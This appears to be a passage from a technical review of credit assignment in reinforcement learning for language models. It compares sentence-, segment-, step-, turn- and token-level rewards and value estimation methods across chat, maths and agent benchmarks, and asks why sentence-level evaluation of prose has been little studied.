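$$\mathcal{H}(s_t) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_t) \log \pi(v \mid s_t)$$

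A new segment begins wherever the entropy exceeds a cutoff of 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is the uncertainty of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. The idea is that the start of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest of it. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave average segment lengths of about 10 to 22 tokens.

The reward model again learns from preferences between whole responses, and scores each response by the average of its segment rewards. PPO then maximises the sum of the segment rewards, so if a typical segment earns a positive reward, the policy can increase its total by writing more segments. Yin and colleagues therefore adjust each reward using the mean and spread typical for its position in a response. They then divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

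Long reasoning needs other rules for splitting the text, because a model may write thousands of tokens without clear paragraphs. The method in *RREDCoT* (2026) cuts the text at keywords, then merges the neighbouring pairs with the lowest total entropy until a set number of segments remains.

### Results in chat

Qiu and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the sentence-level model averaged 80.7%, 2.7 points more than the response-level model. The gain was largest on reasoning questions. When each model picked the best of 32 sampled answers, the sentence-level model's picks had an AlpacaEval win rate more than 5 points higher.

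The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent, after reinforcement learning with these reward models and with those of Yin and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting model, and Yin and colleagues used a fixed reference model, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Starting model | Response | Sentence | Segment | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
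| Llama 3.2 3B (Qiu and colleagues) | 56.0 | 60.3 | – | 55.1 |
| Phi-3 mini (Yin and colleagues) | 27.1 | 25.6 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Phi-3.1 mini (Yin and colleagues) | 19.4 | – | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 8B (Yin and colleagues) | 21.2 | – | 25.1 | 23.8 |

Scoring by segment beat scoring whole responses by 4 to 7 points and scoring single tokens by 1 to 4. The evidence for scoring by sentence is mixed, with a win of about 4 points in one experiment and a loss of 1.5 in the other. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues' sentence baseline cut the text at every comma and colon as well as at full stops, while Qiu and colleagues used a trained segmenter. Even with that segmenter, the token-level reward scored slightly higher in one test on Arena-Hard, by 63.8% to 63.0%.

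Length explains part of the apparent gain from sentence rewards. Before adjusting for length, Yin and colleagues' sentence baseline beat the response-level one 32.9% to 29.1%, but its answers were 21% longer. Qiu and colleagues' ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, show a similar pattern. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones cut the average length from 558 to 219 and the raw win rate from 78.4% to 54.9%, but the length-adjusted rate fell only from 60.3% to 57.9%. The smallest of three segmentation models had the lowest raw win rate but the highest length-adjusted one. All of these policies used the same random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

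Yin and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of where rewards are placed from the effect of the reward model's quality. When their segment-level model gave one score at the end, the length-adjusted win rate was 27.2%, almost the same as the 27.1% with an ordinary response-level model. The gain to 31.1% therefore came from placing rewards inside the response. That gain disappeared with simpler ways of normalising the rewards (17% to 20%) and when each segment's reward wasn't divided among its tokens (26.0%), so choosing a unit of the right size isn't enough.

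### Sentences early in training, tokens later

The best unit may change during training. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a response's score in two stages. It first replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how much the reward model's score changes, and gives each sentence a share of the total based on those changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

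The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on data about helpful and harmless replies with each stage alone and with both together. Early on, the sentence stage alone earned more reward than the token stage alone, with less drift from the starting model. It was also steadier at high learning rates. By the end, the token stage alone was earning more reward than the sentence stage alone, and both were earning more than ordinary PPO. GPT-4o mini, as the judge, preferred the combined method to the sentence stage alone by 54.5% to 35.4%, and to the token stage alone by 48.6% to 41.6%.

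As with attention weights, all shares are positive, so even a harmful sentence gets a positive reward if the response has a good overall score.

### Asking people to mark the errors

All these methods infer the scores of the parts from a judgement of the whole, but people can also judge the parts directly. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), often called Fine-Grained RLHF, was an early attempt to do this for long answers. Its premise is that annotators struggle to compare two responses that have several kinds of fault, for example when one contains a false statement and the other leaves out half the answer. Marking the location and type of each error gives the model more specific information to learn from.

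The method trains separate reward models for different kinds of error, including irrelevance, factual mistakes and missing information. Irrelevance and factual mistakes appear in particular parts of the text, but missing information doesn't, so its reward model has to score the whole response.

A model can avoid penalties for false sentences by writing fewer sentences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a trade-off between support and coverage in long answers. Strict rewards for supported claims led to answers that were better supported but covered less. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. Combining rewards for support, coverage and relevance gave the best balance.

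### Process reward models for reasoning

In mathematics, the natural unit to score is a step of reasoning, often a line or a sentence. A process reward model scores each step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines such a model as a function that divides a response into runs of consecutive tokens and gives each run a number. Under this definition, a response-level reward model is a process reward model that treats the whole response as one run.

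In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar numbers of correct answers on grade-school maths problems, but feedback on steps was better at preventing faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. In 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* used human labels to train a model to score steps on harder problems. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this work showed that step-level supervision can improve reasoning, and the labels were released as a dataset called PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that later work also found that process reward models, which score steps, improve reasoning more than outcome reward models, which score final answers, particularly in mathematics.

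These results don't directly show that step rewards are better for reinforcement learning. The OpenAI experiment used its reward models to choose among many sampled solutions, but didn't train the model that wrote them. A reward model can be good at choosing among existing solutions and still guide training poorly once the policy has adapted to it.

Labelling steps also requires a rule for carried-over errors, such as the one in the last sentence of the pen answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the common solution, which is to label only the position of the first wrong step, so the steps after it need no label. Suppose a model gives the first sentence a 95% chance of being correct and the second a 20% chance. Its estimate of the chance that the second sentence is the first error is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

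### Labels without annotators

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers began to estimate them by sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the method. A language model completes the solution $N$ times from the end of step $t$, and the label is the share of completions that reach the reference answer $v^*$:

$$\text{label}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer}_j = v^*\}$$

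If the pen answer is completed 20 times from each sentence, 18 completions might reach 72 after the correct first sentence and one after the sentence with "62". The labels would be 0.90 and 0.05. These are close to the invented values used earlier because the method estimates the value of the text so far, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step may get a high label if a strong model later fixes the mistake, and a correct step may get a low one if it leads into difficult algebra. The labels are also noisy. With 8 completions and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points.

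The survey reports that automatic labels can be worse than those from human annotators or language-model judges, but that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree makes them more reliable. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a model trained on labels from sampled completions had an F1 score of 27.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution. The F1 score balances finding errors against recognising correct solutions.

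Better results are possible without step labels. An 8-billion-parameter model with Nikulkov's two penalties, trained only on whether final answers were correct, scored 44.9 on the same benchmark. The best model in that comparison was trained with step labels and scored 78.3, but it also had 72 billion parameters, so the labels may account for only part of the difference.

Two newer methods are meant to make labels cheaper. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model writes out its reasoning, labels every step, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only that prediction. The developers then use the step labels directly, although the judge was never given correct step labels to learn from.

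In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took labels from the probabilities that a mixture-of-experts model uses to pick experts for each token. They found that steps tended to be better when the total probability of the chosen experts was high and steady. They scored solutions by this measure and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to predict the scores from the text.

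They tested it by having language models rewrite their own solutions from the lowest-scoring step onwards. Across five models and six benchmarks, it was best or tied for best in all 30 combinations. Its average advantage over the strongest earlier process reward model was 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the language model. This shows that the scores help to find steps worth rewriting, but not that they would be safe to train on, since a model can be confident and wrong.

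### Paragraphs in long documents

Research reports have no single correct answer, and one score for a whole report has to cover thousands of tokens. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared paragraph rewards with a single document reward, using GRPO for both. In the paragraph version, the model writes eight candidates for the next paragraph, all continuing the same text. A Gemini model scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on how well it follows the outline, fits the preceding text and addresses the question. GRPO then compares the eight candidates' average scores.

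Paragraph rewards gave higher overall scores on DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of long research reports:

| Starting model | Before training | Document reward | Paragraph rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

The same Gemini model supplied the rewards and graded the results, which could favour a policy that had learned what that model scores highly. But human annotators who ranked the three versions' outputs from best to worst put them in the same order on average. The version trained with paragraph rewards had an average rank of 1.84, compared with 2.41 for the version trained with the document reward and 2.72 for the untrained model.

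With Qwen3-8B, using the sum of the paragraph scores as a single reward raised the result from 33.4 to 34.2. Giving each paragraph its own reward raised it further, to 35.6. About a third of the improvement therefore came from more detailed scoring, and two thirds from assigning the scores to separate paragraphs.

Smaller units were not always better. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers varied the number of segments per document. The score rose from 34.3 with two segments to 37.0 with six, then fell to 33.2 with eight and was 33.6 with ten. They suggest that very small segments harm the coherence of the whole document.

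Process rewards can also apply to the thinking a model does before it writes. *R2-Write* (2026) describes rewards for the passages in which a model criticises and revises its draft. A judge checks whether the problem the model identified is real, whether the proposed change fits the grading criteria, and whether the final text includes that change. With Qwen3-8B, these rewards made the thinking 20% shorter than ordinary reinforcement learning did and kept the gains in writing quality.

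Xu and colleagues call the rewards of all other paragraphs interference and remove them from each paragraph's update. Removing the rewards of earlier paragraphs is right, but an opening paragraph that defines its terms well can make every later paragraph better, and this method gives it no credit for that.

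## Can credit be assigned to parts of a response without scoring them separately?

The final reward alone can give different parts of a response different credit, as long as the trainer can estimate the chance of success at the points between them. Take a weaker model that solves the pen question only half the time. In a new set of invented figures, its chance of success is 0.5 before it writes anything, 0.6 after the correct first sentence and 0.1 after the sentence with "62". The finished answer gets a reward of 0. Each sentence's credit is the change across it:

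| Sentence | Before | After | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pens." | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| "At 2 dollars each that is 62 dollars." | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "The price is 62 dollars." | 0.1 | 0 (the reward) | −0.1 |

The credits add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the starting chance. For a response with $K$ parts, where $V_k$ is the chance of success just before part $k$,

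$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (V_{k+1} - V_k) + (R - V_K) = R - V_1$$

Such a sum telescopes, meaning that the values in the middle cancel.

The credits add up to the correct total even if the values in the middle are wrong, but how they are divided among the sentences is only as accurate as those values. If the trainer had estimated the chance after the first sentence at 0.2, the credits would be −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. They still add up to −0.5, but the correct sentence now gets most of the blame.

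### Sampling new endings from the middle

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) gets these estimates by sampling, much as developers do when they label steps for a process reward model. It samples nine new endings from the current policy after each reasoning step, then credits every token in a step with the change in estimated value from the start of that step to its end. It does not train on the extra endings.

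Each ending has its own pass-or-fail label, so VinePPO uses more information than the single final reward provides. Its estimates are unbiased but noisy. In the pen example, the change is +0.1 across the first sentence and −0.5 across the second. With nine endings at each point, the standard errors of these changes are 0.23 and 0.19. One answer is therefore usually enough to detect the mistake, but the small credit for the correct sentence only becomes clear when averaged over many answers.

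Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on two sets of maths problems, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They tuned the settings for PPO and changed only the value estimates for VinePPO. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy in every case, with a larger lead on the harder problems. Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. Both methods trained on the same number of responses, but VinePPO received more labels because it also checked all the extra endings.

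The paper also measured how good PPO's value network was. The researchers sampled 256 endings from each step, treated the average as the true value, and counted an estimate as correct if it came within 0.05. The value network's accuracy rose slowly to 65%, while VinePPO's was 70% to 90% throughout training. (With nine endings and a true chance of 50%, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. Most of VinePPO's correct estimates must therefore come from points where success was almost certain or almost hopeless.)

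The value network did much worse at ranking. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. The usual check on a value network had not revealed this, since the network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the final rewards. A network can achieve that by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps of the same solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that this is why methods without a value network, such as GRPO, do as well as PPO, since the credit assignment they give up was barely working. Later recipes such as SAO train the value network more thoroughly beforehand, so these measurements may not apply to them.

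### Fewer points, chosen better

Most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so sampling after each one wastes computation. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, choose the points more carefully. Their method, SPO, has three stages:

1. **Partition.** SPO marks every token that had a low probability when the model wrote it, since the answer could easily have gone another way there. It starts a new segment after every five such tokens, wherever they fall in the sentence.
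2. **Estimate.** It samples nine endings from each boundary and takes the change in value across each segment.
3. **Update.** It applies a segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens in it and masks out the rest.

On grade-school maths problems, the 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% accuracy when trained with SPO and 45.7% with GRPO. SPO also spent less time generating text than VinePPO did, because SPO sampled from fewer points.

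The masking accounts for much of this gain. GRPO with the same mask, but still with one advantage per response, reached 53.6%, and SPO without the mask reached 55.0%. Segment advantages therefore add 9.3 points without the mask and 3.1 points with it. Either change alone brings most of the benefit, presumably because both keep the update away from tokens the model would have written anyway.

Guo and colleagues varied the number of low-probability tokens per segment to compare levels of detail. Segments with two did slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse. The researchers conclude that token-level advantages would add little to segment-level ones, while a single advantage for the whole response is too coarse. They did not test single tokens, but going from two to one is unlikely to help much, since going from five to two helped only slightly.

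Sampling nine endings from every boundary takes too much compute when answers run to thousands of tokens, so for long reasoning SPO builds a tree. The model writes six openings of a fixed length, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete answers. The value of a branch is the average reward of the answers that continue from it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of all branches from the same parent. That average is also the parent's value, so the advantage is again the change in value across a segment. Unlike VinePPO, the tree version also trains on the text sampled to estimate values.

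Guo and colleagues tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained with limits of about 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. These are the scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, under different length limits:

| Limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

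When the token limit is high, the method's lead over GRPO nearly disappears. Better credit assignment mainly taught this model to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find. This fits the method, which gives no credit to a segment that doesn't raise the chance of success, even when the answer is correct.

### Using a value network less often

*Segmental Advantage Estimation*, published in January 2026, keeps PPO's value network but relies on it at fewer points. Ordinary generalized advantage estimation shrinks the weight of later errors by $\lambda$ at every token, so a prediction at every token enters the result. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, let the weight shrink only where a new segment begins:

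$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t\, \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if token } t+1 \text{ starts a segment} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A segment starts at any token whose probability was below a threshold. Inside a segment, the predicted values cancel as in the telescoping sum, so their errors cancel too. Using segments also increases the final reward's effect on much earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 10<sup>−23</sup> under the ordinary rule, but 0.36 if a new segment starts every 50 tokens.

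The theoretical support comes from a bound on the bias. Gong and colleagues assume segments of equal length $M$ and prediction errors that grow exponentially with the distance from the end, at a rate set by $\beta$. The bound for the first token is then proportional to

$$1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta} - \lambda}$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so longer segments can at most halve the bound, but this understates their benefit. The 1 comes from the error in the value at the starting point, which acts as a baseline and doesn't bias the update. The fraction comes from errors in later predictions, which do bias the update, and it shrinks towards zero as segments get longer.

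On four sets of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 41.0% with segmental estimation. The best ordinary version of PPO averaged 38.9%. GRPO averaged 38.1%, measured at an earlier checkpoint because its training became unstable. Gong and colleagues also found gains at 4 and 14 billion parameters. The two-point improvement over PPO is modest, but the method needs no extra samples and changes one line of the PPO calculation.

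### Which turn mattered, and which tokens within it?

Agents may write more than 100,000 tokens over dozens of turns. Zhang divides credit assignment for them into two problems, finding the decisive turn and finding the decisive tokens within it. If an agent calls the wrong tool on turn 3 and does everything else well, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake. After identifying turn 3, a trainer still has to separate the name of the tool from the reasoning and formatting around it.

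Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, used a separate algorithm for each level. The upper level treats a whole turn as one action. It learns two estimates, the value $V(s)$ of a situation and the value $Q(s,a)$ of writing turn $a$ in it, by moving them towards these targets:

$$Q(s,a) \to r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \to \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation after the environment has responded. ArCHer updates each estimate using another estimate, which is called bootstrapping, and this lets it reuse all earlier interactions. The lower level trains the policy token by token with REINFORCE, using $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ as the reward at the end of the turn. It doesn't need the environment.

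The division shortens the chain of bootstrapped estimates. If every token is a step, a final reward has to propagate back through thousands of estimates, and a token-level method took more than ten days to converge on one of the paper's tasks. With one step per turn, the reward propagates through a few dozen at most. Zhou and colleagues found ArCHer about 100 times as sample-efficient as on-policy methods such as PPO. In its basic form, though, ArCHer assigns credit only by turn, so every token in a turn gets the same credit.

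### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Agents often return to the same web page or room, especially when they make mistakes. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats in place of extra sampling. Their method, GiGPO, runs a group of attempts at one task and collects every action that the agent took from an identical state $\tilde s$. It compares the discounted return after each action with the average for that state:

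$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde s)}{F(\tilde s)}, \qquad R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

where $F$ is either the standard deviation or simply 1. GiGPO then combines this with GRPO's usual comparison of whole attempts.

The paper gives an example from WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. If each click is one step and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the returns are 0.95 for the first item, 0.86 for the second and 0 for "next page". With $F = 1$, the advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

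The ranking is right, but the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. Without discounting, the right and wrong items would both have a return of 1.

GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that can take up to 50 steps, and by more than 9 on WebShop. Grouping the states added less than 0.002% to the training time. But the method depends on states repeating exactly. A state that occurs only once has nothing to be compared with, so its step advantage is zero and only the whole-attempt comparison remains. GiGPO also treats two visits to a page as equivalent even if the agent arrived with different information.

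### Credit for each tool call

Tool use has natural boundaries, because the text changes visibly each time a result comes back. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) divides an attempt into three kinds of segment: writing a query, summarising the result, and giving the final answer. Its method, CARL, predicts the chance of success at each boundary and credits each segment with the change. Suppose the chance is 0.3 at the start, 0.8 after a good search, 0.2 after a summary that leaves out the key fact, and 0 after a wrong answer. The search gets +0.5, the summary −0.6 and the answer −0.2. A search for something the model already knew would get about zero.

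CARL relies on a learned value estimate, a kind of estimate that performed badly in the VinePPO measurements. Kumar and colleagues argue that value is easier to estimate in their case, because an attempt has fewer than ten boundaries and a lot changes at each one. They also train the estimator beforehand on the model's own attempts with and without tools. Skipping this step lowered the score on one benchmark by about 9 points.

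On three sets of questions that require searching, CARL beat the best reinforcement learning baseline by 6.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 9.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter one. On questions the larger model could answer unaided, CARL used tools 53% less often than a PPO baseline and was 9.8 points more accurate. No reward penalised unnecessary searches, so the lower tool use came from the credit assignment. CARL also replaces each raw search result with the model's short summary, which may also have contributed to the accuracy gain.

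### Combining turns and tokens

Within a turn, only a few tokens affect the environment directly. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that actions made up less than 16% of the agent's output in four environments, and about 4% in one version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The rest was reasoning. Their method, ActFocus, does not change the advantages, but in the loss it gives less weight to reasoning tokens and more weight to uncertain action tokens. It beat ordinary PPO by an average of 17 points and GRPO by 35.

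He and colleagues argue that the useful signal lies in the actions. They show that uncertainty about action tokens correlates with how much the reward varies between attempts (0.54), while uncertainty about reasoning tokens doesn't. This supports reducing the noise from reasoning tokens, but it doesn't show that they contribute nothing, because the reasoning determines which action the agent picks.

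VETTA, from October 2026, estimates credit at both levels. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one value network with two outputs, one for the value before each turn and one for the value before each token. They compute an advantage at each level and combine them as

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha \big( A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}_j\, A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} \big)$$

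for token $j$ of turn $k$. If a turn has an advantage of +0.3 and its three tokens have −0.1, +0.2 and +0.5, their mean is +0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens end up with 0, +0.3 and +0.6. The turn sets the average and the tokens only move credit around within it. Subtracting the mean proved essential. In a test on WebShop, success was 72.8% with it and 55.0% when the developers simply added the two advantages.

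The following success rates, in per cent, come from the same paper. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of science experiments. The Sokoban agents received a sparse reward.

| Method | Credit for each | ScienceWorld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | attempt | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| GiGPO | attempt and turn | 40.2 | 63.8 |
| PPO | token | 40.6 | 35.4 |
| Turn-PPO | turn | 50.7 | 78.1 |
| VETTA | turn and token | 52.2 | 84.9 |

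Most of the improvement comes from moving to the turn level. Adding the token level brings another 1.5 points on ScienceWorld and 6.8 on Sokoban. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO, and 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 75.2% for GiGPO. These leads are small, and the spread the paper reports comes from repeated tests of the same trained models, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

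VETTA also suggests that value networks can need less compute than is commonly assumed. Its value network keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on value estimates by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success rates were higher than with all 28 layers.

In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate the credit for each action before dividing it among the action's tokens. Their method, FACTOR, returns to two saved points in each attempt, samples four continuations from each and uses the results to train a value estimate. An action's credit is the change in estimated value across it, and these credits add up to the advantage of the whole attempt. To divide an action's credit, FACTOR adds what happened after the action to the input of a frozen copy of the policy. It then compares the probability this copy gives each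 token with the probability the policy gave it.

The token weights are never negative and average 1 within each action. If an action has a credit of +0.6 and its three tokens have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the tokens get credits of +0.3, +0.6 and +0.9. Unlike in VETTA, a token can't get negative credit when its action has positive credit.

The main baseline was SERL, which uses a similar hindsight copy but gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. FACTOR beat it by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, and scored higher in all nine comparisons across environments and random seeds. Training SERL longer to match FACTOR's computing time closed at most about a quarter of the gap.

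Credit for actions again mattered more than credit for tokens. Without action credit, FACTOR lost 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points on the three benchmarks. Dividing each action's credit equally among its tokens changed the scores by +0.2, −1.6 and −2.1. Ma and colleagues also shuffled the credits among the actions of each attempt. This lowered the score by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld but did not lower it on WebShop, so on WebShop at least, the gain can't come from having identified the right actions.

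### What the estimates cost

FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times as much time. Doubling the number of saved points raised the interactions to 5.8 times and added only 0.2 points. Sampling at every turn, as VinePPO does at every step, would cost far more. For an agent with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, nine continuations from the start of each turn would add about 18,700 turns, or some 38 million tokens, to evaluate a single attempt. (This assumes that turns are equally long and that each continuation takes as many turns as the original had left.)

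Sampling from the middle of a response also requires returning to that point. For a maths answer, the software only has to feed in the text so far. For an agent, the environment must also be restored to its earlier state. This is possible in a simulated shop or a saved copy of a code repository, but not after the agent has sent an email or while it is talking to a person. Zhang points out that even re-feeding the text doesn't exactly restore the model's internal state, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the results differ by chance.

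Stored records can't always replace a return to the earlier state. Zhang proves this with a small example in which an agent chooses between two actions based on something the record leaves out, and always succeeds. Each action may have worked only because it suited the hidden circumstances, or either action might have worked in any circumstances. The record is the same in both cases, and Zhang shows that it isn't even enough to determine whether one action is better or worse than the other on average.

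## Why has sentence-level evaluation been studied so little?

Most of the detailed research on small units of text covers steps in mathematical reasoning and turns taken by agents. Researchers have paid much less attention to sentences in open-ended prose, such as essays, summaries and advice. Published papers document several obstacles to this work, but how much each one held it back is mostly inference.

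### Counting papers by unit

Zhang's survey of credit assignment covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and labels each with the unit that receives credit. Some papers have two labels. Counting each under its first label gives these totals:

| Unit | Papers |
|---|---|
| Step | 21 |
| Turn | 17 |
| Token | 15 |
| One of several cooperating agents | 6 |
| Segment or span | 5 |
| Other | 5 |
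| Sentence | 0 |

The count of zero is too low. In 8 of the 21 papers, "step" means a reasoning step, which is often a sentence, while in the other 13 it means an agent's action. The survey classifies VinePPO as token-level, although it gives every token in a reasoning step the same credit. The survey also omits the sentence-level reward model by Qiu and colleagues and the segment rewards by Yin and colleagues. Zhang's listed search terms include "process reward" and "turn-level reward" but not "sentence-level reward", and the survey's starting date excludes Fine-Grained RLHF, which is from 2023.

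Even so, the survey supports a narrower claim about prose. Its list of each paper's main benchmarks includes dialogue tasks for two papers, but no essays, summaries or single chat answers for any. This list isn't fully reliable either, since it gives a maths benchmark for RED, whose developers tested it on general questions. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a heading that contrasts response-level with token-level reward models, but none for sentence-level ones.

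One large project used sentences, but not to assign rewards. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes the training of Ling 2.0, a family of language models with up to a trillion parameters. The developers split each response at common punctuation marks and computed one importance ratio per sentence, a compromise between GRPO's ratio per token and GSPO's ratio per response. They report faster learning and better results on competition maths, but the method doesn't need separate scores for sentences.

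### Where people already judge sentences

Researchers have scored translations sentence by sentence for many years. Tools that detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model) often compare each sentence of a summary or answer with a source document. In both cases, the judge can check the sentence against something outside the response. Similarly, a reader can check whether a step in a maths solution follows from the previous steps.

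A sentence of advice or fiction usually has no such reference. Qiu and colleagues note that step labels are especially hard to produce when correctness is hard to define. The problem also occurs outside prose. Zhang examined 42 of the surveyed papers in full and found that 32 proposed methods for handling missing or unreliable checks on intermediate steps.

Even a successful check doesn't measure a sentence's contribution, since a true sentence can still send an essay off topic.

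### Data and tests for whole responses

Most preference datasets compare full responses, as Ji and colleagues point out, so they lack labels for individual sentences. But token-level methods face the same shortage, so it can't explain why sentences have had less attention than tokens. A more likely explanation is that tokens are more convenient. The model already assigns a probability to each one, so researchers don't have to split the text, and DPO provides token rewards without any extra labels. This explanation is an inference from how the methods work, not a reason their developers gave.

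For open-ended writing, researchers are still working on how to score the whole response. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) called the use of GRPO for long open-ended text "largely underexplored" and attributed this to the lack of objective criteria. Without such criteria, developers usually need a judge model. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) note that this requires either annotated data or a powerful closed model. They tried rewarding the policy's own confidence, but the policy collapsed into predictable text with little content until they corrected the reward.

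Even very long texts may be scored only as a whole. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes training with three whole-text scores, for length, writing quality and format. The length score is 1 within a target range and decreases outside it, so a text three quarters as long as the minimum gets 0.75. The trainer converts each score into an advantage and averages the three advantages. A dull paragraph can lower the writing score, but this reduces the advantage for every part of the text.

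Judging costs may also discourage finer scoring, though cost alone is a weak explanation. *RankBuffer* (2026) reports that ranking responses against one another can be expensive, and proposes reusing already judged responses as a scale. A new response first gets a rough place on that scale, and the judge then compares it only with others in the same interval. Judging 20 sentences separately would take 20 calls for each response, but one call could cover them all.

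The standard tests are also biased towards whole responses. All 2,985 examples in RewardBench compare whole responses, so the 2.7-point gain by Qiu and colleagues shows that their combined scores rank responses better, but not that the individual sentence scores are right. For example, if two equally weighted sentences score 0.7 and −0.5, swapping their scores leaves the total unchanged.

*RRC* (2026), which describes a ranking-based reward for open-ended training, uses AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2 and WildBench, three benchmarks that judge complete answers. Mathematics has better resources for evaluating smaller units, including PRM800K, which has human labels for solution steps, and ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first error. Without an equivalent for prose, researchers can't easily show that one sentence scorer is better than another. This may have discouraged them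 from studying sentence-level evaluation, though that is an inference from the available benchmarks.

### Unclear boundaries and confusing names

Splitting text into sentences can be difficult. Full stops also appear in decimals and code, punctuation rules differ between languages, and a sentence may end in the middle of a token. To handle the last problem, Qiu and colleagues record which characters each token covers and give the reward to the token that contains the end of the sentence.

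These difficulties are manageable. The Ling 2.0 developers trained a very large model using simple punctuation rules to split text into sentences. The difficulty of setting sentence boundaries probably discouraged some work and made results harder to compare, but it doesn't explain why the whole subject was neglected.

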